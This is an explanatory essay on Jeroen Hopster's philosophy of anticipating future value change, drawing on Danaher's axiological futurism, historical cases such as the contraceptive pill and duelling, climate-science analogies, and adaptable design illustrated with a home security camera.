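# Jeroen Hopster on anticipating future value change and its risks

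## How values change and why their future is hard to map

Value change is a change in what a society considers good or bad, in how it understands or ranks those goods, or in whose interests it counts. In *Future value change* (2022), Jeroen Hopster argues that a possible value change should be realistic, and risky where decisions depend on it, to deserve serious attention today. Utrecht University's staff page, *Dr. Jeroen Hopster*, describes him as an assistant professor at its Ethics Institute who studies how morality changes together with technology, concepts and social revolutions. He wrote the paper at the University of Twente as part of the Dutch research programme Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies.

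Hopster's examples of recent value change in Western societies include the new moral weight of carbon dioxide emissions and the higher standing of several animal species. Such shifts matter to engineers who practise value-sensitive design, which builds moral values into a technology from the start. In *Understanding value change*, Ibo van de Poel (2022) points out that values can change after the engineers have finished the design. A device that reflects the best moral knowledge of its day may then count as unacceptable while people still use it.

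### Technomoral change and the scenario method

Technology is one of the things that change values. Philosophers use the term "technomoral change" for changes in moral norms, values or practices that arise from the interplay of technology and morality. In *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, Tsjalling Swierstra (2013) argues that morality consists mostly of routines so familiar that nobody notices them. A new device can upset a routine by revealing something people did not know. For example, hosts used to offer guests cigarettes as a courtesy, until X-rays and computer statistics linked smoking to cancer. A device can also upset a routine by making something newly possible, or by removing the penalty for breaking a rule. People then argue about what they had taken for granted, and either a new routine forms or the old one returns.

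The contraceptive pill is the standard example, and van de Poel's reconstruction of the Dutch case shows how indirectly a technology can change values. Condoms had existed since the Middle Ages, so people already had a way to have casual sex. But Dutch family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives, because the unreliable ones of the time led to unwanted pregnancies and so to abortions. The pill was reliable, so the same concern became a reason to prescribe it. It was also less taboo because women took it separately from sex, sometimes for medical reasons. By 1976, 40% of women in the Netherlands used it. Many people's private views on sex had already begun to loosen before the pill arrived in about 1963, and the pill helped those views become the public norm. The abortion rate hardly changed, because people had come to see pregnancy as something to plan and were less willing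 to accept accidental ones. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this from the properties of the pill.

Researchers in this field therefore tend to write scenarios. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding observed that most methods for assessing new technology cover "hard" impacts, the measurable effects on health, environment and safety. Analysts who did study "soft" impacts, such as changes in roles, norms and identities, still treated morality as fixed. The paper proposes scenarios in which technology and morality both develop and affect each other. Its worked example follows biomedical nanotechnology and the moral rules for experiments on human beings. 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, describes such studies as exercises in "controlled speculation" and wants them to include plausible disagreements,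 because a future in which everybody agrees is not believable.

An earlier research plan, in Ethics and Technology's *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, aimed to "plausibly predict" future controversies, provided that researchers had a fairly clear idea of what would be technically feasible. Hopster's aim is more modest. He writes that predictions about complex societies have often been overconfident, and that an analyst does better to sketch a range of possible futures.

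### Danaher's axiological futurism

John Danaher's *Axiological Futurism* (2021) is the most systematic attempt to lay out the whole range of possible future values. Danaher, a scholar at the National University of Ireland in Galway, noticed that writers on future values usually follow a single technology or a pet theory, arguing, for example, that better surveillance will end privacy. He proposes a systematic study of how human values could change and calls it axiological futurism, after "axiology", a theory of what is good and bad. He does not promise forecasts, noting, as Karl Popper did, that human history runs only once and that people react to predictions about themselves.

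In Danaher's account, a value system has four elements. The first is a list of goods and bads. The second is a view of whose good counts, which might be all humans, all beings that can feel, or even some non-living things of great beauty. The third relates these items to one another, by ranking them and by separating what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means. The fourth is an attitude towards the goods, such as maximizing or protecting them. Danaher concedes that this last element may really belong to the theory of right action, and he leaves it out of his summary table. He puts goods before duties because he thinks that beliefs about the good shape beliefs about duties. For example, a person who does not accept that animals can suffer harm will see no direct duty towards them. He acknowledges that Kantians would dispute this order.

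A value system can change in three ways. The set of beings who count morally can grow, as it did with the end of slavery, or shrink, as it did under fascism. People can also start or stop seeing something as good or bad. Many people, for example, stopped seeing premarital sex as bad once religion became less influential. Finally, people can change how they rank the goods and bads they already recognize.

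Danaher separates intellectual drivers of value change, such as arguments, attractive examples and even fear, from material ones, above all new technology. On the material side, he draws on the historian Ian Morris, who links a society's values to how it captures energy. Foragers, who depended on sharing an uncertain food supply, tended to be egalitarian. Farming societies needed heavy manual labour and passed land down through families, so they came to justify rank, wealth and the policing of women's sexuality. Societies that burn fossil fuels are less tolerant of violence and more equal in politics and between the sexes, though less so in wealth. Danaher doubts that any value change is purely intellectual or purely material, and expects the two kinds of driver to reinforce each other.

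Hopster wants to map what he calls axiological possibility space, the set of all value systems that a society could come to hold. His simplest example starts from the fact that theories of equality differ over equality of opportunity and equality of outcome. If a society can score high or low on each, the result is a 2 × 2 grid in which it cares about both, neither, only opportunity or only outcome. One can also add whole values as dimensions and ask, for instance, where a society stands on equality, freedom and well-being together. Some cells will be empty because certain goods cannot all be at their maximum at once.

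Mapping is the first of several methods Hopster proposes. He would use history, comparisons between cultures and psychological experiments to find out what moves a society from one cell of the map to another. Because any single author has biases, he also recommends structured group work, in which people from several disciplines generate ideas, criticize them and then agree on a result. His first sketch covers one region of the space, with three kinds of intelligence at its corners.

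Danaher himself acknowledges that the grid quickly becomes very large. With *k* high-or-low parameters it has 2<sup>*k*</sup> cells, so thirty parameters give more than a billion, even before considering whose good counts. He suggests using computer models because people struggle to think in more than two or three dimensions. But a computer would not solve the other problem, which is that many of the cells describe worlds that are possible in principle but too far-fetched to be worth planning for, such as one in which the only recognized good is the pleasure people feel while scratching their knees.

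Danaher offers two constraints on future values. The first is evidence from history, anthropology and psychology about what human beings have valued and can value. For example, moral foundations theory holds that human moral thinking has five or perhaps six basic dimensions, and a rival theory traces all moral systems to seven basic games of cooperation. If something like this is right, no society's values will fall far outside those dimensions. The second is existing work in value theory, which Danaher thinks already gives a sense of what could appear on any list of goods, such as pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, knowledge, friendship, beauty, education, health, money, family and food.

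### The dispute over a fixed list of goods

Hopster accepts the evidence from history and psychology and wants Danaher to rely on it more, but he objects to Danaher's list. He finds past value change surprisingly open-ended and describes it in terms of moralization and demoralization, in which a practice gains or loses moral significance.

Hopster's main example of a gained value is sustainability. People clearly articulated and widely endorsed it as a value only from the last decades of the twentieth century, and he does not think it reduces to anything on Danaher's list. The meaning of privacy has shifted from the physical to the informational. His examples of loss are chastity, which has lost much of its moral weight in the West since the 1960s, and bastardy, or birth outside marriage. The English treated bastardy as a grave moral matter until the early twentieth century, but today it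 arguably has no moral significance for them. A list of the values philosophers now recognize is therefore likely to be too narrow. Hopster would instead use sliding scales for how much moral significance people give to something and how far they regard moral questions about it as having objective answers.

Despite this disagreement, Hopster calls Danaher's framework the most rigorous one available, and later in the same year the two published a joint paper, *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022). Their collaboration doesn't settle whether the objection is fair.

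Part of Hopster's criticism reads Danaher more strictly than his text requires. Danaher introduces his list of goods with "things like" and ends it with "and so on", which Hopster omits when he quotes the list. Danaher also includes additions and subtractions as one of his three kinds of change. His account can therefore cover bastardy, either as a bad that the English removed from their list or as a re-ranking that raised the children of unmarried parents to the same level as everyone else.

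Chastity is hard to treat as another subtraction because nothing like it appears among Danaher's examples. A list that philosophers compile now tends to leave out values their own culture has stopped caring about. Yet Swierstra stresses that many men and women held on to chastity after the pill. Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, cite surveys in which the share of Americans who saw nothing wrong at all with premarital sex rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s, so many still saw something wrong with it. Moral foundations theory includes a dimension of purity and would have captured this value where the philosophers' list did not, which counts in favour of Hopster's view that empirical evidence should outweigh conceptual work.

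Danaher could reply that privacy itself has stayed constant and only its conception has changed. Early in his paper he separates an abstract value from the conceptions people form of it, so a society can stay committed to justice while coming to think that justice requires progressive taxation. I think this reply works, but an engineer who designs a database needs the conceptions, and a map of those can still go out of date. Anyone who drew a grid for privacy when it was a physical notion would have chosen physical dimensions and left out the informational one.

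Sustainability is the hardest of the four to settle. Danaher could call it a new combination of old goods, such as health and food, secured for people who do not yet exist, together with some concern for living things and ecosystems, which are already on his list of possible moral subjects. A paper by Benjamin Hofbauer lends this some support. According to the summary in *Designing for value change* (Umbrello, Steinert and de Wildt, 2022), Hofbauer examines how geoengineering challenges sustainability by way of well-being, justice and nature, which are all much older values. Energy justice and energy democracy raise the same puzzle. Van de Poel, introducing a set of papers on energy systems, counts them as newly emerging values, but each name combines an old value with a field of application.

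Whether a combination counts as new depends on what a value is. Van de Poel contrasts two traditions. Many psychologists treat values as part of an individual's personality, and in Shalom Schwartz's influential theory, people can re-rank the ten universal values but never add to them. On a more sociological view, values are shared ideas of the good that members of a society expect one another to respect, and new ones can arise. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, Van de Poel and Kudina (2022) draw on John Dewey's philosophy to develop a view closer to the sociological one. They understand values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and use to work out what is morally at stake in a new situation. When existing values do not resolve the situation, people may form a new value and carry it into later ones.

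On this view, sustainability can be a new value even if a philosopher can break it down into familiar parts, because people now use it to notice and judge things they used to overlook. This way of counting values seems more useful for anticipating change. Danaher can probably defend his list if he keeps it abstract enough, but that makes it less informative. Someone with the complete list in 1900 would still not have known that sustainability would emerge, or what people would demand in its name.

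Danaher introduced the list of values to narrow the space of possibilities. But if new values can appear and old ones can change their meaning, as Hopster objects, the space is larger than Danaher supposed and still includes the world of knee-scratchers. Hopster therefore needs another way to exclude that world, and he looks to what could develop from the world as it is now.

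## Which value changes count as realistic possibilities

### Real and realistic possibilities

A real possibility is a state of affairs that could still come about, given what the world is like at a certain time. Hopster takes this definition from Gregor Betz's *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016). Real possibility is narrower than the kinds of possibility philosophers usually discuss. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, conceptually possible if it fits the meanings of the concepts involved, and physically possible if it breaks no law of nature. It is possible in all these senses for a country to give up money and private property within a week, but this is not a real possibility because the country could not change that much so quickly from its present state.

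For Hopster, a possibility is more remote the harder it is to bring about, so real possibilities can also become more or less remote as the world changes. In 1900, a moral rule about when doctors may switch off a ventilator was a remote possibility, but by the 1960s hospitals needed one.

Nobody can observe directly which possibilities are real. Betz, a philosopher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, points out that calling something really possible means claiming that our knowledge does not exclude it and that we know everything there is to know about the matter. Nobody could claim such complete knowledge about the future of human values. Hopster therefore introduces a more modest notion, the realistic possibility, which is what we judge to be a real possibility to the best of our knowledge. Such judgements can be wrong, so people may prepare for a change that could never have happened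 or overlook one that is already on its way.

Hopster counts a value change as a realistic possibility if it meets two conditions. First, our background knowledge must not exclude it. He takes this requirement from Betz's *What's the worst case?* (2010), which deals with systems, such as the global climate, for which nobody can make reliable probabilistic predictions. Second, there must be positive support for the possibility, such as a well-understood mechanism that could produce the change or a historical precedent, since what has happened before could, other things being equal, happen again. Hopster gives an example from climate research, where the geological record of mass extinctions and rapid temperature shifts is a reason to take radical long-term change seriously.

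Without the demand for support, almost anything would count as possible to someone who knew little enough. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav gives the example of a six-year-old who wonders whether the child next door has hacked an offline Minecraft world while the computer was switched off. Nothing the six-year-old knows excludes this, but only because they know so little about hacking. Katzav also notes that nobody can check a climate prediction against everything that is known. The same must hold for values, so an analyst can only check a possible value change against the knowledge that seems most relevant.

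### Where support can come from

Hopster suggests starting with the problems a society will have to solve. He draws on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who sees moral norms largely as responses to the difficulties of living together. If that is right, the major challenges of the coming decades should provoke moral responses, and an analyst can ask which practices people might moralize. This approach seems more useful for predicting where values will change than how they will change. A long water shortage, for example, could make people value sharing more, or make them more protective of what they have.

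Predicting the direction of a value change requires a more specific mechanism, and *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, which Hopster wrote with eight colleagues, describes several. One case is the end of duelling in Britain. Gentlemen used to duel with swords, which few people outside the aristocracy owned or could use. Pistols required less skill and were easier to obtain, so businessmen and tradesmen could duel as well. Hopster and colleagues draw on the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah to argue that once duelling no longer set aristocrats apart, it stopped being a way to defend one's honour and began to look vulgar or comical. Early pistols were so inaccurate that duels became less deadly, so danger does not explain the decline.

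Scholars dispute even this mechanism. The historian Robert Shoemaker, whose research supplies much of the evidence, found that the vast majority of London duellists were still gentlemen in the late eighteenth century. He attributes the decline of duelling to a gentler ideal of honour and to other ways of defending a reputation, such as going to court. If scholars cannot agree on why a well-documented practice ended two centuries ago, few mechanisms of future value change will count as well understood.

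A second mechanism works through what the paper calls payoffs, meaning anything a person stands to gain or lose by an action. People sometimes believe that a practice is wrong but continue it because they would lose too much by switching to an alternative. A technology that greatly reduces those losses can change their behaviour quickly. Payoffs can also affect the beliefs themselves, since people who see no alternative to a practice may regard it as natural and never ask whether it is wrong.

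The plough shows how a technology can stabilize values. In societies that farmed with hoes and digging sticks, men and women shared the work fairly evenly. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength and is harder to combine with childcare, so men came to do most of the farming while women worked in the home. The economists Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that cultures with a history of ploughing have less equal gender norms today, and that fewer women in them work for pay, sit in parliament or own firms. The effect is small, but it remains after they control for income, religion and many other factors. Hopster and colleagues call this kind of environment a moral niche. It favours certain norms, and those norms give rise to institutions that reinforce them. Plough cultures, for example, tended to develop dowries, which made daughters expensive and strengthened the preference for sons.

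The norm persists even though most people in these countries no longer plough. This matters for anticipating value change because it shows that a norm can long outlast the conditions that produced it. Hopster would like a general account of what stabilizes and disrupts values, but he says none exists yet.

In *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025) argue that concepts also play a part in how technology changes morality. They are replying to a classification by Danaher and Henrik Sætra, in which technology changes morality by altering people's decisions, relationships or perceptions. Danaher and Sætra use mechanical ventilation as an example of technology giving people new options, because it allowed doctors to keep a body alive after the brain had irreversibly stopped working. Hopster and colleagues argue that this leaves out the concept of brain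 death, which became more widely accepted after a Harvard committee's report in 1968. Once doctors could describe such a patient as dead, they could justify disconnecting the ventilator and removing organs while the heart was still keeping them in good condition. New norms followed, including the "dead donor rule", under which removing organs must not cause the donor's death.

The authors describe concepts as second-order mediators that shape the moral effects of the changes in Danaher and Sætra's classification. Familiar concepts can also slow moral change. If doctors had kept the older concept of death, which depended on the heart and lungs, removing a vital organ from a brain-dead patient on a ventilator would have counted as killing. A scenario that describes only the machine can therefore miss much of what determines its moral effect.

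Finally, Hopster asks whether some signs reliably indicate that a value is about to change. Moral disagreement is an obvious candidate, but he leaves open whether it is reliable or whether its reliability depends on the kind of disagreement. He raises a similar question about values that have long been stable. A value that has survived criticism from many points of view may be more secure than one that nobody has questioned.

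Lundgren (2023) would give disagreement a much larger role. His commentary on Danaher, *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, proposes that the field focus on disagreements and on comparing different value systems. One advantage is that researchers can observe disagreements now. A committed minority also sets a kind of precedent by showing that people can live by a value. But some moral disputes last for centuries without either side winning, so disagreement seems better evidence that a change is possible than that it is coming. Studying disagreement also doesn't help researchers anticipate values that nobody has thought of yet.

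### Three candidates

Hopster accepts that our knowledge may not strictly rule out the world of knee-scratchers, but he rejects it as a realistic possibility because nothing supports it. No society has come close to it, and no known mechanism would make people stop valuing food, health and each other's company.

A return to strict chastity norms in the West is a harder case. Hopster discusses chastity only as a value that has declined, so this application of his test is not his own. There is plenty of precedent, but precedents count only if other things are equal, and reliable contraception has since removed one of the main practical reasons for the old norms by separating sex from pregnancy. But norms can survive without their original reasons, as with the plough, and many people still disapprove of premarital sex. The historian of ethics Robert Baker calls people who try to restore an earlier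 moral order "moral irredentists". It therefore seems realistic that stricter norms could regain ground in parts of Western societies. A general return to the norms of 1950 is more remote, and would probably require either losing access to contraception or some new reason for restraint.

Future condemnation of factory farming has the most support of the three. Hopster and colleagues treat it as a moral revolution that may already be under way. They cite a 2015 poll in which nearly a third of Americans said that animals should have the same rights as people. Yet meat production and consumption in Europe and North America have risen steadily since the 1960s. Technology has contributed to both trends. Antibiotics and vaccines made it possible to keep animals in industrial conditions, out of public sight, while activists have used hidden cameras and social media to expose those conditions.

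The best support comes from the payoff mechanism and a precedent. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that the campaign against slavery benefited from having a workable alternative, wage labour. Plant-based meat, or meat grown from cells, could help the campaign against factory farming in the same way. Vegetarian food has long been available, but many meat-eaters find it unsatisfying, so a substitute would probably have to taste like meat and be affordable.

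Hopster has also named the treatment of animals when asked about moral revolutions that might still occur, and he suggests virtual reality as a possible trigger. An installation could let people experience the life of a factory-farmed animal, which might change how they see factory farming. This is weaker support than the payoff mechanism, because footage of farms has already reached a large public without reversing the rise in meat consumption, although virtual reality may affect people more than video does.

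Passing the test gives people a reason to include a value change when they consider the future, but it does not make the change likely. Hopster and colleagues say that firm predictions about attitudes to factory farming may be premature, and the test does not require such predictions.

### How much support is enough?

In his 2022 paper, Hopster does not say how much support a possible change needs. Katzav raises this problem for several accounts of possibility, though not for Hopster's. He argues that if any evidence is enough, requiring evidence excludes hardly more possibilities than requiring only that our knowledge not rule them out. Even the knee-scratching example would have a little support, since scratching can be pleasant and some philosophers have held that pleasure is the only good.

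The best reply comes from Hopster's own work on a different subject. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) defends the principle that society should sometimes act against a serious threat before the science is certain. The principle needs a minimum level of plausibility, or people would have to take precautions against every imaginable disaster. Hopster accepts that the boundary may be vague and contested, but points out that there are clear cases on either side. He sees no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G networks damage health, so this fear doesn't justify precautions, however terrible the imagined damage. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet deserves attention, even though its timing is very uncertain. Above the minimum, the greater the possible harm, the less evidence is needed to act.

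The 2021 paper also lists considerations for deciding whether a possibility has reached the minimum. Besides mechanisms and precedents, they include independent lines of evidence, the level and quality of expert agreement, and whether the system is likely to produce surprises.

This reply applies fairly well to values. Factory farming and the knee-scratchers are clear cases on opposite sides, and the test can be useful even if the boundary between them is vague. But the reply does not help two analysts who disagree about chastity, a case closer to the boundary. They could not appeal to expert agreement either, because research on moral change is still young.

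Katzav's own proposal is stricter. He counts something as possible only if we do not know it to be false and it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures the domain's circumstances and mechanisms. To establish a possibility, we must show how something like those circumstances and mechanisms could bring it about. The knee-scratchers would clearly fail this test. But nobody understands value change as well as climate scientists understand the climate, so a strict reading might exclude factory farming too.

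A compromise, which neither author proposes, would require supporters of a scenario to name a mechanism, give at least one past case in which it plausibly operated, and say which of its conditions hold today. The factory farming scenario would pass, since abolition is a plausible past case and alternatives to meat are at least in development. Supporters of the chastity scenario would have to say what could now replace the fear of pregnancy. This test would not produce a sharp threshold, but it would clarify what the two analysts disagree about.

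### What an observer in 1700 would have missed

Requiring support can also exclude too much. Suppose a philosopher in 1700 had applied Hopster's test to sustainability. No society the philosopher knew of had held it as a widely shared and clearly stated value, and the industrial economy that later made it urgent did not exist. The philosopher might well have found no support and dismissed the possibility that it would become such a value. But people later came to hold it, so it must already have been a real possibility in 1700.

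Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, describes a closely related mistake that he calls the "verificationist fallacy", which is to conclude that a scenario is impossible, and so irrelevant, because nobody has shown it to be possible. His example is the 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on model simulations. The models did not include the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the report understated the uncertainty.

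The objection is awkward for Hopster because it resembles his own criticism of Danaher's list of goods. A list of the mechanisms and precedents that scholars recognize today may be too narrow for the same reason.

Hopster's definitions partly answer this objection. Whether a change is a realistic possibility is judged on the knowledge available at the time, so a change that fails the test is unsupported, not impossible. The philosopher in 1700 could have been reasonable and still wrong, and later observers with more knowledge could have corrected the judgement. Hopster therefore avoids half the fallacy, because he does not infer that unsupported changes are impossible. But he does recommend leaving them out, and some of them will matter.

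Another reply, which Hopster does not give, is to describe possible changes more broadly. People in 1700 knew that a village could cut down its woods faster than the trees grew back, and that communities make rules about shared land and condemn those who break them. This gave them reason to think that people might one day condemn using up what later generations need, but not to expect the modern concern for carbon emissions and the global climate. An observer can therefore sometimes anticipate the general direction of a change without anticipating its specific content. However, the broader the description, the less it helps anyone decide what to do.

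Even a broad description will miss some changes. Betz warns against a second mistake, treating an outcome as impossible because every scenario proposed for it has failed. There may be scenarios nobody has thought of. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, he recommends that policy-makers expect surprises and take this into account when they deliberate. This advice would suit Hopster's project better than dropping the demand for support, which would make cases like the knee-scratchers count as realistic possibilities again. Planners could prepare specifically for the value changes that pass the test, and keep some ability to change course in case people come to care about something nobody anticipated.

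## Why Hopster looks first at harmful value changes

Even after the two-condition test removes far-fetched cases, more value changes may remain than anyone can prepare for, and some will matter more than others. Hopster therefore adds a second filter for people who have to make decisions, such as engineers, who he says should look for the realistic changes that would do serious harm. Someone who only wants to understand how values could develop can skip this filter and study the full range of changes. Hopster takes the idea from a debate among climate scientists.

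### The argument from climate science

Climate scientists combine the results of many computer simulations of the atmosphere and oceans to project how far temperatures will rise under different levels of emissions, and how likely the climate is to cross certain tipping points. Hopster considers this careful work, but he thinks it mainly serves scientific understanding. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall needs to know instead about the outcomes that would do the most damage, including those at the extremes of what the models project.

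Hopster's argument depends on the probabilities being unreliable. If they were reliable, the government could weight each outcome's damage by its probability and get what it needs from the same projections. He points to measurement errors, natural variability, simplifications in the models and the danger that combining models magnifies their biases. He argues that when uncertainty is this deep, refining the likelihoods of different futures may not help much, and that decision-makers learn more by asking which grave harms are realistic.

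He then extends the argument to values. Their future is at least as uncertain as the climate's, because value change probably depends more on historical accident and philosophers have no models comparable to those of climate science. If likelihoods are a poor guide for climate policy, they should be an even worse guide for anticipating values.

Hopster's example is the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water back south, keeping Europe mild. He calls this system the Gulf Stream, which is only one part of it. According to Hopster, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considered a collapse this century "highly unlikely". He says it is probably still a realistic possibility and would do major harm.

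The IPCC (2007) called a large abrupt change in the circulation this century "very unlikely"; "highly unlikely" is not a term on its scale. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0–10%. Most people would find a one-in-ten chance, the top of that range, alarming for a disaster on this scale. In 2021 the IPCC instead expressed "medium confidence" that no abrupt collapse will occur before 2100. It uses "confidence" to describe the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, not a probability. The IPCC also said in 2021 that abrupt changes in ocean circulation cannot be ruled out and belong in risk assessment. Hopster welcomes this emphasis, and his criticism fits the earlier reports better.

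Newer research is mixed. Keating, in *Is global warming tipping key Atlantic ocean currents towards ‘collapse’?*, describes a 2025 study of 34 climate models that found a collapse of the Atlantic circulation unlikely this century, because winds over the Southern Ocean keep drawing deep water to the surface. Another 2025 study ran models past 2100, where most simulations stop. The circulation eventually shut down in 67% of the runs with very high emissions and in 25% of those with low emissions. In August 2026, Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat* reported a study in which the circulation survived more than 5°C of slow warming but could tip at 2°C if warming was fast.

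These results don't establish a probability of collapse. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models* (2026) calls that probability "poorly constrained". It mentions an experiment in which two of ten simulations ended in collapse, which would suggest a probability of 20%. But with only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%, even if the model is perfect.

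The harm is much clearer. According to research that Keating cites, cold extremes could approach −20°C in London, and arable farming could cease across much of the UK. In November 2025, Iceland's climate minister said the country had designated a possible collapse as a national security concern. Hopster has this kind of decision in mind, one made without waiting for scientists to agree on a probability.

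The same example shows why likelihoods still matter. Without decades of modelling, nobody would know that a collapse is realistic or that slower warming might prevent it. Hopster accepts this and wants other methods to complement the projections.

One such method is the storyline, a physically consistent account of how events unfolded in the past or could plausibly unfold in the future. Storylines are not assigned probabilities, and they typically follow several hazards that occur together. A storyline for a coastal city might describe a storm surge that arrives at high tide, after a week of rain has filled the river, and then trace which roads flood and which hospitals lose power. Planners can use it to find the city's weak points without knowing how often such a week will occur.

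The scenarios that philosophers write about technology and morality already resemble storylines. Hopster therefore thinks they should not be replaced by the computer models that Danaher suggests. He would use maps of possible values to make the scenarios more rigorous, for instance by revealing combinations that the philosophers had overlooked.

### Starting with the harm

Hopster's procedure begins by identifying which value changes would matter most morally, either because they would defeat a design's moral purpose or because they would make the design harmful. Engineers and ethicists then ask which of these changes are realistic. If any are, engineers should make the design adaptable so that they can limit the damage.

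Someone could also start with the realistic changes and pick out the harmful ones, in principle with the same result. But nobody can list every realistic value change, so the starting point affects which ones people think of. Engineers who ask which values are most likely to change will probably think of the ones people already argue about. If they instead ask what would make their product harmful, they may notice an assumption that nobody currently disputes.

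A home security camera can show how the steps fit together, though Hopster does not work through a product himself. Suppose its makers understand privacy as control over personal data, so they encrypt the footage, delete it after a month and give only the owner access.

The camera could become harmful if people returned to a more spatial idea of privacy and objected to being in view of a camera at home, whatever happened to the footage. Encryption would not help a guest, a cleaner or a teenager who feels watched. This change is realistic, since people used to understand privacy mainly in physical terms. More recently, people found Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, intrusive even when it was not collecting information, as Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) point out in *Value Change and Technological Design*.

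Security could also come to outrank privacy, so that people expected households to share their camera footage with the police and distrusted anyone who refused. Cameras bought to deter burglars would then monitor the whole neighbourhood. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest that social media foster a negative emotional climate and that people come to care more about security as a result. That could start such a shift, which gives the possibility some support, but routine sharing of footage would take further steps.

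The second step also removes candidates. If people came to believe that deleting footage of a person was a kind of killing, they would see the monthly deletion as an atrocity. But there is no precedent or known mechanism for such a change, so the makers can ignore it.

### Why not calculate the expected harm?

Suppose the makers compare two value changes over the camera's ten-year life. All the numbers here are invented. There is a 60% chance that people will come to see electronics that nobody can repair as wrong, and the harm from the camera's glued casing would then be 5 on some scale. There is a 10% chance that the spatial idea of privacy will return, and the harm would then be 100. By likelihood, the makers should deal with the casing first. Expected harm, which is probability multiplied by harm, gives the opposite ranking:

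- Casing: 0.6 × 5 = 3
- Spatial privacy: 0.1 × 100 = 10

Expected harm seems to capture what Hopster cares about, but he doesn't recommend calculating it. The calculation needs a probability, and the evidence doesn't establish the figure of 10%. If the true probability were 2%, the expected harm would be 2 and the casing would come first again. The history of privacy can show that a return to the spatial idea is realistic, but not whether the chance is 2% or 20%. Hopster thinks trying to predict which value changes are particularly likely may be futile. Under his procedure, the makers would prepare for the change in privacy at either figure, because it is realistic and the harm would be serious.

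A defender of expected value could reply that calling a change "realistic" is already a rough estimate of its probability. Hopster also holds, in his work on precaution, that graver harms require less evidence, which is close to crudely multiplying probability by severity. This reply is largely right, but it leaves open how precise the estimate has to be. Two people who could never agree on whether the probability is 2% or 20% may still agree that a change is realistic, which is enough when the precaution is as cheap as a lens cover. Hopster's procedure helps less when precautions are expensive, because the difference between 2% and 20% may then decide whether they are worth paying for.

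### What adaptable design involves

Hopster recommends adaptable designs without explaining how to make them. Van de Poel had already addressed this in *Design for value change* (2018), which discusses adaptability, flexibility and robustness. Van Der Weij, van de Poel and colleagues later explained how these three differ.

An adaptable design is one whose parts or settings people can alter, such as an app with adjustable preferences. A design that is flexible in use is one that people can use in different ways without altering it. One example is a thermostat that people can adjust by hand, so that a household can act on a new view of energy use. A value-robust design remains good enough without alteration when people rank or understand the relevant values differently.

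An adaptable camera might run software that can learn to blur guests' faces. A flexible one might stand on a movable base, so the owner can point it at the garden instead of the sofa. A value-robust camera might have a cover that closes over the lens whenever somebody is home. Everyone in the room could see that the lens was covered, so the camera would fit both the informational and the spatial idea of privacy from the start.

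Van Der Weij and colleagues advise designers who want value robustness to write down several sets of values and choose the option with the best average score across them. This advice fits poorly with a focus on harm. One camera might score 10, 10 and 1 under three sets of values, while another scores 6 under each. The first has the better average, 7 against 6, but does very badly under one set. A designer who follows Hopster would presumably choose the second, and so would one who takes "good enough" literally.

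Adaptability can also introduce risks. If a manufacturer can add face-blurring to a camera through a software update, it can add face recognition the same way. In a society that had come to rank security above privacy, that update would count as adapting the camera to new values. A cover that the owner closes by hand is safer in this respect because no update can open it. Designers therefore have to decide who can adapt the product and how easily.

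They will also fail to foresee some changes. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend running small trials before a technology spreads, and then monitoring how values develop throughout its working life. Engineers designed wind turbines chiefly for sustainability, for example, and health became a relevant value once studies found that the noise was affecting people who lived nearby. A trial with a few turbines might have revealed this while the design was still cheap to change.

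### Whose values define harm?

The comparison with climate change is weakest on how to judge harm. People disagree about how much to spend on flood defences, but almost everyone counts a flooded village as a loss, and people in 2100 almost certainly will too. When values change, the standards people use to judge harm may change as well.

Judging harm by present values tends to favour the status quo. If the makers of battery cages for hens had followed Hopster's procedure before the European Union banned the cages, they would have put growing concern for animals near the top of their list of dangers, since it threatened the purpose of their design. Many people today regard that concern as moral progress. A Dutch family doctor in 1950 might likewise have named the acceptance of premarital sex as one of the worst possible changes. This bias is awkward for Hopster, who thinks that disruption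 can be good and that a society can be stuck with norms it would reject on further thought.

His third step removes part of the problem, because it has engineers adapt the design rather than prevent the value change. Housing with movable partitions would have let farmers give hens more space once people demanded it. When the danger is that new values will make an old design harmful, the procedure makes it easier for a society to act on those values.

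The problem remains when the value change itself seems harmful. If households were generally expected to share footage with the police, that would be a serious loss of privacy by today's standards, but most people might by then see sharing as a civic duty. A designer who makes sharing technically difficult protects what people value now, but also takes a small step towards value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so fixed that later moral change is hard or impossible.

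People's present values aren't always clear, either. Van de Poel discusses what the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls pluralistic ignorance, in which people follow a norm they privately reject because each believes the others accept it. One of her examples is female genital cutting, which remains widespread in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso although surveys find little support for it. An analyst who inferred values from behaviour alone would count the end of this practice as a threat to what people value. The camera example involves a simpler version of the problem, since the owner, the cleaner and the teenager may already disagree about what counts as harm.

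Van de Poel also separates explaining a value change from judging whether it is desirable, and he asks whether moral values themselves can change or only people's beliefs about them. If only the beliefs change, the standard of harm stays fixed, but nobody can be certain that today's beliefs match it. If moral values change, the harm that a camera does in 2060 may depend on the values of 2060. Either way, a designer can't assume that present values give the right answer.

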